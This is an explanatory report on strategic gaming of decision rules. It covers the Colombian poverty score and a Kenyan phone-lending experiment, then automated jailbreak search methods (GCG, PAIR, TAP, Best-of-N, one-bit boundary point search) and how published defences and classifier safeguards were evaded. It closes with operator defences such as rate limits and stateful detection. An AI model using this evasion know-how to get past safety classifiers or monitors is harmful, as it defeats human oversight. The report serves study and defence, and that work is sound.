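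In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the firm's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ) or by *k*, depending on the circumstances. The first factor is 10 when γ is 0.9. The second, *k*, is the largest number of different profiles that applicants could disguise as the same profile. Applicants with long memories keep responding to rules the firm has already dropped, so its corrections take longer to work.

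These results describe the worst possible sequence of applicants, and a real firm may do much better. They also assume that the firm doesn't choose its rules at random. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) examines a firm that draws a rule at random each time, and either shows applicants the rule before they respond or tells them only the probability of each rule. Showing them the rule is also better for the firm. Its average error can then approach that of the best fixed rule over time, which no method can guarantee if applicants know only the probabilities. The random draw protects the firm against an adversary who chooses which applicants to send next, even if the applicants themselves see which rule was drawn.

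### Revealing part of the rule

A firm can also disclose only part of its decision rule. A technology company might tell job candidates that it will ask about certain topics, or a lender might say that it ignores collateral. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies firms that must tell the truth but don't have to reveal everything.

In one of their examples, scores run evenly from 0 to 2, and people at 1.9 or above are qualified. Raising a score by one point takes one unit of effort, and certain acceptance is worth one unit, so applicants will move up to 1 point to get in. The best published threshold is 2, the maximum score. Everyone who starts at 1 or above can reach it, so the firm wrongly accepts those who start between 1 and 1.9 and decides only 55% of cases correctly.

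Now suppose the threshold is still 2, but applicants think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. Someone at 1.8 or above already expects a 90% chance of passing. Moving up to 2 adds only 10 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only for people above 1.9, who have to move less than 0.1. Everyone else stops at 1.8 or doesn't move at all, and the firm's accuracy rises to 100%.

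In this example, the firm only has to keep quiet, because its applicants already believe that the threshold is one of those two values. With a small change to the example, partial disclosure can do better than silence. Suppose applicants also think there is a 50% chance that the threshold is 1, which leaves 45% for 1.8 and 5% for 2. Moving from 1.8 to 2 now adds only 5 percentage points to their chances, so qualified people between 1.9 and 1.95 don't move to 2 and are rejected. If the firm truthfully announces that the threshold isn't 1, applicants go back to thinking there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, and the firm decides every case correctly again.

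But the firm must know what applicants believe. In the example, it succeeds because they are mistaken in exactly the way it needs. Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the best disclosure is computationally intractable (NP-hard) when applicants' beliefs can take any form, but they found efficient solutions for some simple beliefs, such as that every threshold in a range is equally likely.

### What if the firm misjudges its applicants?

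A firm that publishes its rule has less to guess, but it still needs to know how far people can move. If the limit in the first example is 0.3 instead of 0.2, applicants from 0.5 upwards can reach the threshold of 0.8, and the firm wrongly accepts 10% of the population. If the limit is 0.1, the firm wrongly rejects the 10% between 0.6 and 0.7. These errors are serious, but they grow in proportion to the firm's misjudgement. When the rule was hidden, an arbitrarily small mistake by applicants could cause an error of 20%.

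In the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) notes that researchers generally assume the firm knows what applicants gain from acceptance and how much money or effort each change takes. Most also assume that applicants choose the best possible response. Researchers still have no standard way to model people who know only part of the rule, and the results on secrecy above each depend on a particular assumption about how people guess the rule.

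Hardt and colleagues tested what happens when the assumed costs are wrong. They used data on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and estimated how much revenue a spammer would lose by changing various features of a message. They again simulated the gaming, and their method did better than a standard classifier even when the cost estimates were considerably off and there was only a little gaming.

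Even perfect knowledge of the costs may not be enough to find the best rule. The problem is manageable when costs have a simple structure, as with books, where the cost depends only on how many the family has and how many it needs. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve. No efficient method can always find one unless P and PLS, two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

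### Colombia's poverty score

Some evidence comes from Colombia, where a real decision rule became known. In the 1990s the government began a Census of the Poor, which used answers about housing, education, income and family members to give each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. Local governments interviewed the families and processed their answers.

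Sometime after July 1997, the central government gave municipal officials the formula for the score in a presentation and a pamphlet. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined about 18 million individual records from 1994 to 2003. From 1998 onwards, far more people had scores just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time. Separate household surveys, in which nobody had a reason to cheat, showed no such gap.

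Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the recorded scores. So in most cases, whoever changed a score probably did it by changing the answers instead of typing in a new total. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% scored below the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31.

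These patterns suggest that officials did much of the cheating, although some families may have lied too. Local politicians could win votes by making more people eligible, and the jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. Camacho and Conover estimate that about 3 million people had their scores changed, at a cost of roughly 7% of the health and social security budget. They describe this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and some of those who gained may have been truly poor.

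The timing closely fits the release of the formula, but this was not an experiment, and people were also gradually learning that they needed a low score as well as an interview. Some politicians had also exploited the system before 1997, arranging large numbers of interviews just before elections while many families still believed that an interview was enough.

Like the firm that chose 0.6, Colombia had published a threshold without allowing for gaming. It had also given the formula to the people who controlled the data, who could change an answer with almost no consequence unless someone caught them. A rule can't allow for gaming by people who can enter whatever they like. Checks on the data are more useful against them, and the jump was slightly smaller in places with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation, where politicians probably faced closer scrutiny. The government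 introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, but Camacho and Conover cite a study that found individuals manipulating the new census too.

### The Kenyan phone experiment

The best direct test of publishing a rule comes from Kenya, where lending apps base loan sizes partly on how people use their phones. For *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built an app that recorded similar data and recruited 1,557 people around Nairobi to install it. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app inferred about them. One weekly challenge offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner".

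The researchers first measured how hard it was to change each behaviour. They randomly assigned people challenges that paid them to do more of one thing, such as 3 shillings for every text they sent. In their model, a person changes a behaviour by an amount equal to the reward for each action divided by a cost, which represents how hard the behaviour is to change. This cost was 0.035 for sending fewer or more texts and 0.591 for making more calls.

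They then compared a standard rule with a robust one. The standard rule used the behaviours that best predicted the target before anyone had a reason to cheat. For income, it deducted 0.395 cents for every outgoing text, so the average person should send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395/0.035). The robust rule allowed for this response by cutting the deduction to 0.107 cents, which should reduce texts by only about 3 a week, and by keeping most of its weight on outgoing calls, which were harder to change.

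Participants received one rule or the other at random. Some were told only what they would be paid for, while others saw the exact weights and had a calculator that showed how changing their behaviour would affect their payment. The table shows the typical error in the weekly payments, averaged over three targets (income, intelligence and overall phone activity). The average payment was about $3.

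| Rule | Error when hidden | Error when published | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 | 23% |
| Robust | $3.80 | $4.31 | 13% |

Publishing the standard rule made it 23% less accurate. But a firm that had to publish its rule could switch to the robust one, which would have an error of $4.31, compared with $4.00 for a secret standard rule. Björkegren and colleagues therefore estimate that transparency increases error by about 8%. They consider this an upper limit, because a secret rule might leak.

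Both rules were more accurate when hidden, so the price of opacity, as Ghalme and colleagues define it, was negative. Their theory allows for either result. The payments probably explain much of the difference. They rose gradually with each call or text, so a participant who guessed slightly wrong lost only a few cents, whereas a loan applicant who stops just short of the threshold gets nothing.

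The experiment also suggests that people are poor at guessing a hidden rule. High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. Participants who tried to imitate them without seeing the rule made about 7 fewer calls and sent about 14 more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded. Those who saw the rule made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. But all these averages had wide margins of error, and none was clearly different from zero.

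The comparison of errors also rests on only 216 to 252 weekly results for each of the four combinations. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income and in intelligence, and a lender with a more accurate rule would have more to lose from gaming. People also had only a week for each challenge, whereas real borrowers can share advice for years.

The results give some support to the assumption that people respond to incentives, but less to the assumption that a firm knows how hard people find it to change their behaviour. The researchers asked 177 people, including academics and staff at the Kenyan research centre, to predict how much participants would change their behaviour. The forecasters ranked the behaviours fairly well but overestimated how easy manipulation would be. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour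 than someone at the 10th. A rule designed for the average person will therefore be too strict for some honest applicants and too lenient for some skilled gamers.

### When changing is a good thing

All these studies measure success by how well a rule identifies what people were like before they responded to it. That makes sense for the Kenyan experiment, since nobody becomes richer by sending fewer texts, but less sense when people respond by making real improvements.

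Podimata explains the difference in terms of causal features, which affect whether a person is qualified, and proxy features, which affect only how qualified the person looks. A student who studies more changes a causal feature, while one who moves to a weaker school to get a better class ranking changes a proxy. In credit scoring, paying off debt changes a causal feature, while piggybacking changes a proxy.

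The result of the threshold example changes if the extra 0.2 is a real improvement. With a published threshold of 0.6, applicants between 0.4 and 0.6 improve, become qualified and are accepted. The firm makes no mistakes, and an extra 20% of the population is qualified. With a threshold of 0.8, the same people can't reach it, so they have no reason to try. A firm that treats all change as gaming would therefore discourage the effort it should want. Hiding the threshold doesn't help either, because people who guess too low will stop improving too soon.

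Publishing a rule is most attractive when the rule relies on features that cause the outcome. The same is true of giving a counterfactual explanation, which reveals part of the decision boundary along with its advice. But it is hard to tell causal features from those that are only correlated with the outcome. For example, a correlation between household books and school results doesn't show whether buying books would help a child. Even pure gaming can occasionally be informative. Björkegren and colleagues point out that if the people a firm wants to select can change a feature more easily than others can, their response to the rule helps to identify them.

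### Probing automated deciders

People who don't know a rule can pool what they have learned. Ghalme and colleagues describe OpenSCHUFA, a German data-donation platform that collected samples from the public to reverse-engineer the secret SCHUFA credit score. Pooling could reduce the advantage of people who know many other borrowers. But donors can supply only their own records, so they can't choose inputs close to the decision boundary as someone with query access can.

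Query access makes probing much faster. In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI models that choose from a fixed list of answers. They found that the probabilities returned with each answer were enough to steer a model to a chosen wrong answer. The median number of queries per success ranged from 17 to 72 across the models.

Companies use such models to route complaints, classify legal clauses and rank security problems, and the person affected often writes some of the text that the model judges. Changing that text can take almost no effort and doesn't change the underlying facts. The published threshold of 0.8 worked because nobody could raise a score by more than 0.2. A firm that relies on one of these models has no such limit, so it can't make gaming harmless just by setting a stricter threshold.

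## How does automated search use answers to find jailbreaks?

A chatbot's safeguards screen text that the user writes, so someone who wants a forbidden answer can keep rewriting the request, using each reply to decide what to change next. Researchers have automated this process, and the number of queries it takes depends partly on how much each reply reveals.

### The search loop

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, write the problem as a search for a prompt *P* such that

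JUDGE(*P*, *R*) = 1

where *R* is the model's reply to *P*, and JUDGE is a test that returns 1 if the reply contains the forbidden content and 0 if it doesn't. The methods for solving it have a common structure, which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe as a loop. The searcher proposes some prompts, scores the results, keeps the prompts that did best and uses them to propose new ones. A person typing by hand follows the same loop as a computer program.

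The hard step is telling whether a change to a request helped. Suppose a safeguard classifier gives each request a suspicion score and blocks any that score above 0.5. A small change lowers one request's score from 0.97 to 0.94. If the search program receives the scores, it can keep the change, and 15 more reductions of the same size would get the request through. But if it only receives "blocked" both times, it can't distinguish this change from a useless one.

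### Five methods, from gradients to a bare yes or no

GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses gradients to choose which tokens of a prompt to change. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, so the searcher has to run the model on their own computer. The company behind a commercial chatbot sees nothing until the searcher tries the finished prompt on the chatbot, where it may not work. Chao and colleagues found that prompts developed on Vicuna, an open model, worked on GPT-3.5 57% of the time but on GPT-4 only 4% of the time.

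Output probabilities are the next richest kind of feedback. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, started from a hand-written prompt, made small random changes and kept those that made a compliant reply more likely. They couldn't run this search on Claude, which didn't return probabilities, but they jailbroke the Claude models in other ways. Two earlier searches stopped working when OpenAI changed the feature they relied on, which let users adjust token probabilities. The attack on the last layer used the same feature.

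Chao and colleagues' method, PAIR, needs only the target model's text output. A second language model reads each refusal and rewrites the request. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which develops several versions of the request at once and discards the unpromising ones before sending the rest. Without that filtering, TAP needed nearly twice as many queries.

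*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes Best-of-N, a method that sends random variations of the same request until one works. It uses the answers only to decide when to stop.

| Method | What guides the search | Queries per request | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients | About 256,000 | 56% on Vicuna, 2% on Llama 2 |
| Random search | Output probabilities | Up to 10,000 steps, with up to 10 restarts | 100% on GPT-4o and Llama 2 |
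| PAIR | The reply's text | At most 90 | 48% on GPT-4, 73% on Gemini Pro, 0% on Claude 2 |
| TAP | The reply's text | About 29 on average for GPT-4 | 90% on GPT-4 |
| Best-of-N | Nothing except when to stop | Up to 10,000 | 89% on GPT-4o, 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

Good proposals can make up for poor feedback. GCG gets the most informative feedback of these methods but needs the most queries, because text can't change by tiny amounts as an image can, and Nasr and colleagues note that small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. PAIR gets less informative feedback, but its attacker model proposes whole rewritten requests based on familiar kinds of persuasion, so more of its attempts are worth making.

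Best-of-N compensates for poor feedback by making many attempts. With 100 attempts per request, it succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-4o, at a total cost of $9, and on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If every request were equally hard and each attempt independent, a 41% success rate after 100 attempts would rise to almost 100% after 10,000. The actual rate was 78%, so some requests must be much harder than others.

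Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the number of attempts, *N*, and roughly followed a power law, −log(success rate) = *aN*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. From the first 1,000 attempts on text, they predicted the success rate after 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, which makes forecasts far beyond the tested range less reliable.

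### Who decides what counts as a jailbreak?

The success rates in the table come from different sets of requests and different judges. PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 was 48% in its own paper but 60% in the TAP paper. Chao and colleagues deliberately chose a cautious judge. It counted as jailbreaks only 7% of the replies that human experts considered harmless, but it missed 47% of those the experts considered jailbreaks, so their rates may well be too low.

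Other judges make the opposite error and count failed attacks as successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller version of PAIR on three open models and judged the results in three ways. PAIR's average success rate was 91% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, 46% according to a trained classifier, and 21% according to a language model that checked whether the reply was specific and convincing. For attacks that translated the request into a less common language, the first method gave 96% and the last 2.7%. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 replies chosen for judging merely translated the request back into English.

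Repeated attempts also make success more likely. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without any jailbreak, the language-model judge rated at least one reply as harmful for half of the requests. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

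### What happened to the old success rates

Newer models resist the 2023 methods much better, though to varying degrees. *aiXamine* (2026) scores models from 0 to 100 on robustness to PAIR. GPT-4o scored 5 and GPT-5 scored 75. Claude 3.5 scored 41 and Claude 4.5 scored 96, but Gemini 3 scored only 20.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Claude models on 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful.

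| Method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial test) | Not tested |
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewrite, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Some of the decline from the 2023 figures reflects stricter judging. The scorer that guided PAIR's search against Opus 4.8 flagged about half of all attempts as successes, and the panel confirmed only 15.5% of those. The table also shows that methods that used the model's replies did far better against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 than methods that didn't. Their successes usually came within the first one or two rewrites, so a longer search added little.

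Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worse than Fable 5, especially against a single persuasive rewrite. Franco had to use a newer attacker model for the Fable 5.1 tests, which may explain part of the difference.

Universal jailbreaks are harder to find because they have to work across many requests. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known techniques on each company's flagship model, in five areas covering weapons and cyberattacks. The first 1,000 were random, and experts guided the choice of the other 500. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of requests in at least one area.

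| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues left out every method that adapts to the target's replies. The zeros therefore show that two companies have blocked the low-effort, widely known techniques, but not how well their models would withstand an adaptive search.

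### Twelve defences that failed

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, showed that testing a defence without adapting the attacks to it can be misleading. They designed attacks to suit each of 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

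One defence trained a model to ignore injected instructions. It let through only 2% of a fixed set of attacks, but an automated search succeeded against it 96% of the time. Four other defences were separate filters, similar in principle to safeguard classifiers. The search received each filter's confidence score along with its decision, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth. As in the suspicion-score example, the searcher could see when a request was getting closer to the threshold.

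The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tasks, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This comparison favours the humans, because only one of them had to succeed at each task.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and tested whether a defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Some of these defences might still deter an attacker with little time or money. But the results show that a low success rate for a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

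### One bit per query

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers had a much better record against human attackers. Anthropic generates their training examples from a written "constitution" that defines which content is harmful and which is acceptable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier that checks the user's input and another that checks the reply as the model writes it. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, more than 3,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people play the part of attackers, produced only one fully successful universal jailbreak.

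A user of such a system typically learns only one bit of information, whether it blocked an input. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues point out in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that earlier automated attacks relied on more information, such as classifier scores or gradients. Random guessing doesn't help, because a strong classifier blocks nearly everything and the searcher can't tell which attempts came close.

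AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, announced in February 2026, reports that a fully automated search using only one bit of information per query found universal jailbreaks against two of the strongest systems in use.

| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score on harmful biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | About 660,000 | About $330 | 25.5%, or 68% with better prompting |
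| OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 | About 800,000 | About $210 | 75.6% |

The scores measure how much of the required technical detail the answers contained. Without the attack, the average score against Constitutional Classifiers was 0%. The jailbreaks also worked on questions that AISI hadn't used in the search. To get past the main model's own refusals, which are much easier to defeat than the classifiers, AISI used a simple jailbreak that a person had found.

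Each query cost at most a twentieth of a cent. The search used many more queries than PAIR's 90 but far fewer than the 5.3 billion Ito and colleagues needed to copy a very small network from labels.

An outsider would need much more than $330 to develop and run this attack. AISI spent months developing it, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with AISI's help. The search also triggered the classifiers repeatedly, and AISI ran it against OpenAI's system on accounts that were exempt from bans. On an ordinary account, that many flags would probably have led to a ban long before the search finished. AISI adds that Constitutional Classifiers are designed to resist less skilled attackers with smaller query budgets. The result still shows that hiding a classifier's scores isn't enough to protect it.

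### What defenders did next

A month earlier, Anthropic had described a successor to the original system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that attackers had found two weaknesses in the previous generation. They could scatter a request through harmless material, or have the model disguise its reply so that a classifier reading only the reply would miss the meaning. The researchers therefore built an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request.

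This classifier increased computation by half. To reduce this, the researchers added a lightweight first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the full classifier. In the final version, the first stage uses the protected model's internal signals, which takes almost no extra computation. That version refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with the 0.38% reported for the original system.

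Cunningham and colleagues invited people to attack each version with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 |
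| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 28 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 |

In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version. That result alone is limited evidence of improvement, because at the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together provide better evidence. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, where the old rate would have produced about 19. The comparison is rough because the questions and rewards changed between rounds. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

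In May, Anthropic researchers tested how well the new classifiers withstand AISI's search, which the figures above don't measure. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the search against the company's deployed classifiers and tried the results on 25 harmful biology requests. The attack evaded the latest classifier for 92–100% of the requests, depending on which of three Claude models the classifier protected.

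Zhu and colleagues also found that complicated jailbreaks make weaker models' answers less useful, as defenders had hoped, but affect stronger models less. Across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy on science tests, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. With AISI's attack, Opus 4.6 lost 2%.

The evasion test assessed each exchange separately, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have noticed the search while it was running. AISI recommends batch-level monitoring to catch such searches while they are running. It says both Anthropic and OpenAI have developed measures against this attack.

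Safeguards have still made jailbreaking slower for skilled people. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, Davies compared two models released six months apart. The first took his team about 10 minutes to break with a known attack, and the second took more than seven hours. He attributed the difference more to deliberate investment by the companies than to general improvement in the models. The protection was also narrow, as one model withstood his team for about five hours on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. At the time of the talk, the team had broken every model it had tested.

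### The same search by red teams and attackers

AISI's testers and a criminal would run the same loop and learn the same things from the answers, but they would use a successful prompt differently. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes experts who look for vulnerabilities so that companies can strengthen their safeguards. AISI told both companies about the one-bit attack before publishing, and withheld the code, the attack texts and some details of the method. Timm and colleagues gave the affected companies full transcripts in private. Developers can also train new classifiers on the jailbreaks that testers find, which may improve the next version.

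An attacker keeps the jailbreak prompt secret and uses it for as long as it works. While the search is still running, an operator who sees only the queries may be unable to tell an attacker from a researcher.

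## Can an operator stop probing without hindering honest users?

An operator can make each answer less informative, limit how many answers an account gets, or look for suspicious patterns in the questions. It can also hide that a safeguard has acted, as Anthropic briefly did in June 2026. Each of these measures hinders honest users to some extent, and often hinders a determined attacker less than the operator hoped.

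### Coarser and noisier answers

Suppose the lender with the logistic model rounds its scores to whole percentages. The three queries that revealed the model now return 38%, 82% and 18%. The same calculation as before gives weights of 2.01 and −1.03 and a bias of −0.49, close to the true values of 2, −1 and −0.5. Rounding to the nearest 10% doesn't help much either. For an applicant with average debt, the copy's approval threshold is an income of 0.23 instead of 0.25.

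The lender could instead add random noise to each score. If the noise typically shifts a score by 5 percentage points, the outsider can send the same query 100 times and average the answers. Independent errors partly cancel, so averaging *n* answers divides the typical error by √*n*, here to half a point. Similarly, if the lender deliberately gives the wrong label 20% of the time, a majority vote over 25 repeats is wrong only about 0.04% of the time. The wrong labels raise the number of queries the outsider needs from 20 to about 500, but they also give one in five ordinary applicants the wrong decision.

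The lender can prevent this by always giving the same noisy answer to the same query. The outsider then asks about many different applicants and fits the three unknown numbers to all the answers at once, so the errors cancel again. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) showed that one defence against outsiders who choose their queries strategically failed against a standard method of learning from examples. The paper suggests that an operator may have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent copying.

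More elaborate defences distort the scores to mislead anyone who trains a copy on them. *QUEEN* (2024) tested several of these defences against seven ways of training a copy of an image classifier. The table shows how well the copies performed.

| What the operator does | Copy trained directly on the answers | Best of the seven copies |
|---|---|---|
| Returns full scores | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Rounds the scores | 79.9% | 80.3% |
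| Returns only labels | 73.1% | 76.5% |
| Distorts the scores (MAD) | 67.2% | 79.9% |
| Distorts the scores (ModelGuard) | 54.0% | 76.5% |
| Distorts the scores (QUEEN) | 0.5% | 70.2% |

The distortions are much less effective once the outsider adapts. QUEEN made direct copying useless, but an outsider who corrected for the distortion, or ignored the scores and used only the labels, still got a copy that scored about 70%. Rounding made almost no difference. These copies were made by querying with ready-made images. When the outsider generated artificial queries instead, removing the scores hurt the copies much more, but those copies were worse even with the scores.

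Without scores, a website that uses a moderation tool can't pick out borderline cases for human review, and a rejected loan applicant can't tell how far they were from the threshold. Withholding scores may also do little to prevent jailbreaks, since AISI's automated search needed only one bit per query.

An operator could instead offer answers designed for one honest purpose. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes an interface for checking whether a model treats groups fairly, and proves that recovering the model from the resulting probe is NP-hard. The proof covers only exact recovery in the worst case, so someone might still build a rough copy. The auditor also can't use such a probe to investigate a problem it wasn't designed for.

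### Limits and prices for each account

A limit on queries per account works only if accounts are hard to get. The February 2026 distillation campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites two more campaigns from a report Anthropic published in September, one far larger and one that forwarded requests from real customers.

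| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, reported in February | Over 16 million | 24,000 | About 690 in total |
| Campaign attributed to Alibaba | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 27 a day |
| Largest campaign in the September report | 151 million | 3,500 | About 470 a day |
| Relay of customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day |

A limit of 100 queries a day would have hampered the largest campaign but left the average account in the relay unaffected. It would also have hampered honest research. Franco's jailbreak study, for example, began with 7,826 harmful requests, and one account would have needed about 78 days to send each one once.

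Raising prices has a similar problem. A tenfold rise would increase the bill for AISI's search against Constitutional Classifiers from $330 to $3,300, which is still small compared with the work behind the attack. Every other customer would also pay ten times as much.

The operator can make accounts harder to obtain. Anthropic has strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often exploited these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Many honest researchers also get access through these routes.

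### Detection that remembers past queries

Someone searching for a decision boundary tends to send many nearly identical queries, each of which may look innocent on its own. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector for this pattern in queries to image classifiers. It stores a compact description of each image an account sends, then measures the average distance from each new image to the 50 most similar earlier ones. If the distance is too small, the operator closes the account.

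The researchers ran the Boundary Attack against a classifier with this protection. The attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, about one every 51 queries. This is close to the maximum rate, because the detector needs 50 earlier images for comparison and starts again after each detection. An attacker who lost an account at each detection would need nearly 300 accounts to alter one image. Changing the images to disguise their similarity reduced detections, but not below about 100.

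This cost is substantial only if accounts are expensive. The reseller network that ran more than 20,000 accounts had enough for about 70 such attacks. The detector also can't catch someone who develops the altered image on a private copy and sends only the finished image.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images. If those flags were independent, an honest user who sent 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once and losing the account. The researchers acknowledged that a lower rate might be necessary in practice. A fairness auditor who tests 60 slightly different versions of one photograph behaves much like an attacker.

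*Blacklight* (2020) introduced a detector that compares each query with recent queries from all accounts and rejects close matches. It doesn't depend on account bans, so opening more accounts doesn't help an attacker. The detector clears its stored queries daily, and *Blacklight* estimated that even the fastest attack would take about three years if the attacker waited for each reset. But two strangers who upload the same popular photograph may also trigger a rejection.

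Blacklight, which rejects queries that are too similar to earlier ones, stopped every attack in its original tests. Three years later, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023), Feng, Fawaz and colleagues adapted attacks to Blacklight and three similar defences, and raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. Each rejection gives the attacker information about how different queries must be to pass, and the adapted attacks used that information to avoid detection.

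A stricter similarity test catches more attacks but also rejects more honest queries. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derived upper bounds on the detection rate for a general class of these defences. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) added randomness to the similarity test, which makes its threshold harder for attackers to learn.

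Text is harder to monitor because two requests can share a purpose without sharing any words. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that added up suspicion over a conversation. Across 6,000 conversations, it raised an alarm in only 12.1% of those that ended in a successful jailbreak, and in 15.1% of the rest. Some of the rest may have been failed attacks, so not all of those alarms necessarily affected honest users. But stopping the same number of conversations at random would, on average, have caught more of the successful jailbreaks.

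### Watching many accounts together

Davies and colleagues recommend batch-level monitoring as a defence against searches like theirs. An operator could start by counting refusals. Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse about 0.05% of real traffic, so an ordinary customer can expect about one refusal per 2,000 queries. Someone who deliberately probes the classifier's boundary gets far more. Counting refusals should quickly flag a careless search, but it would also flag an honest red team. AISI didn't measure how well batch-level monitoring works.

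Distillation is harder to detect from refusals because ordinary questions about mathematics or coding don't trigger them. Operators therefore try to link the accounts involved. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The 151-million-exchange campaign was detected because it used one fixed prompt. A careful distiller can avoid these mistakes, and an operator that links accounts too readily may connect strangers who only share a university network.

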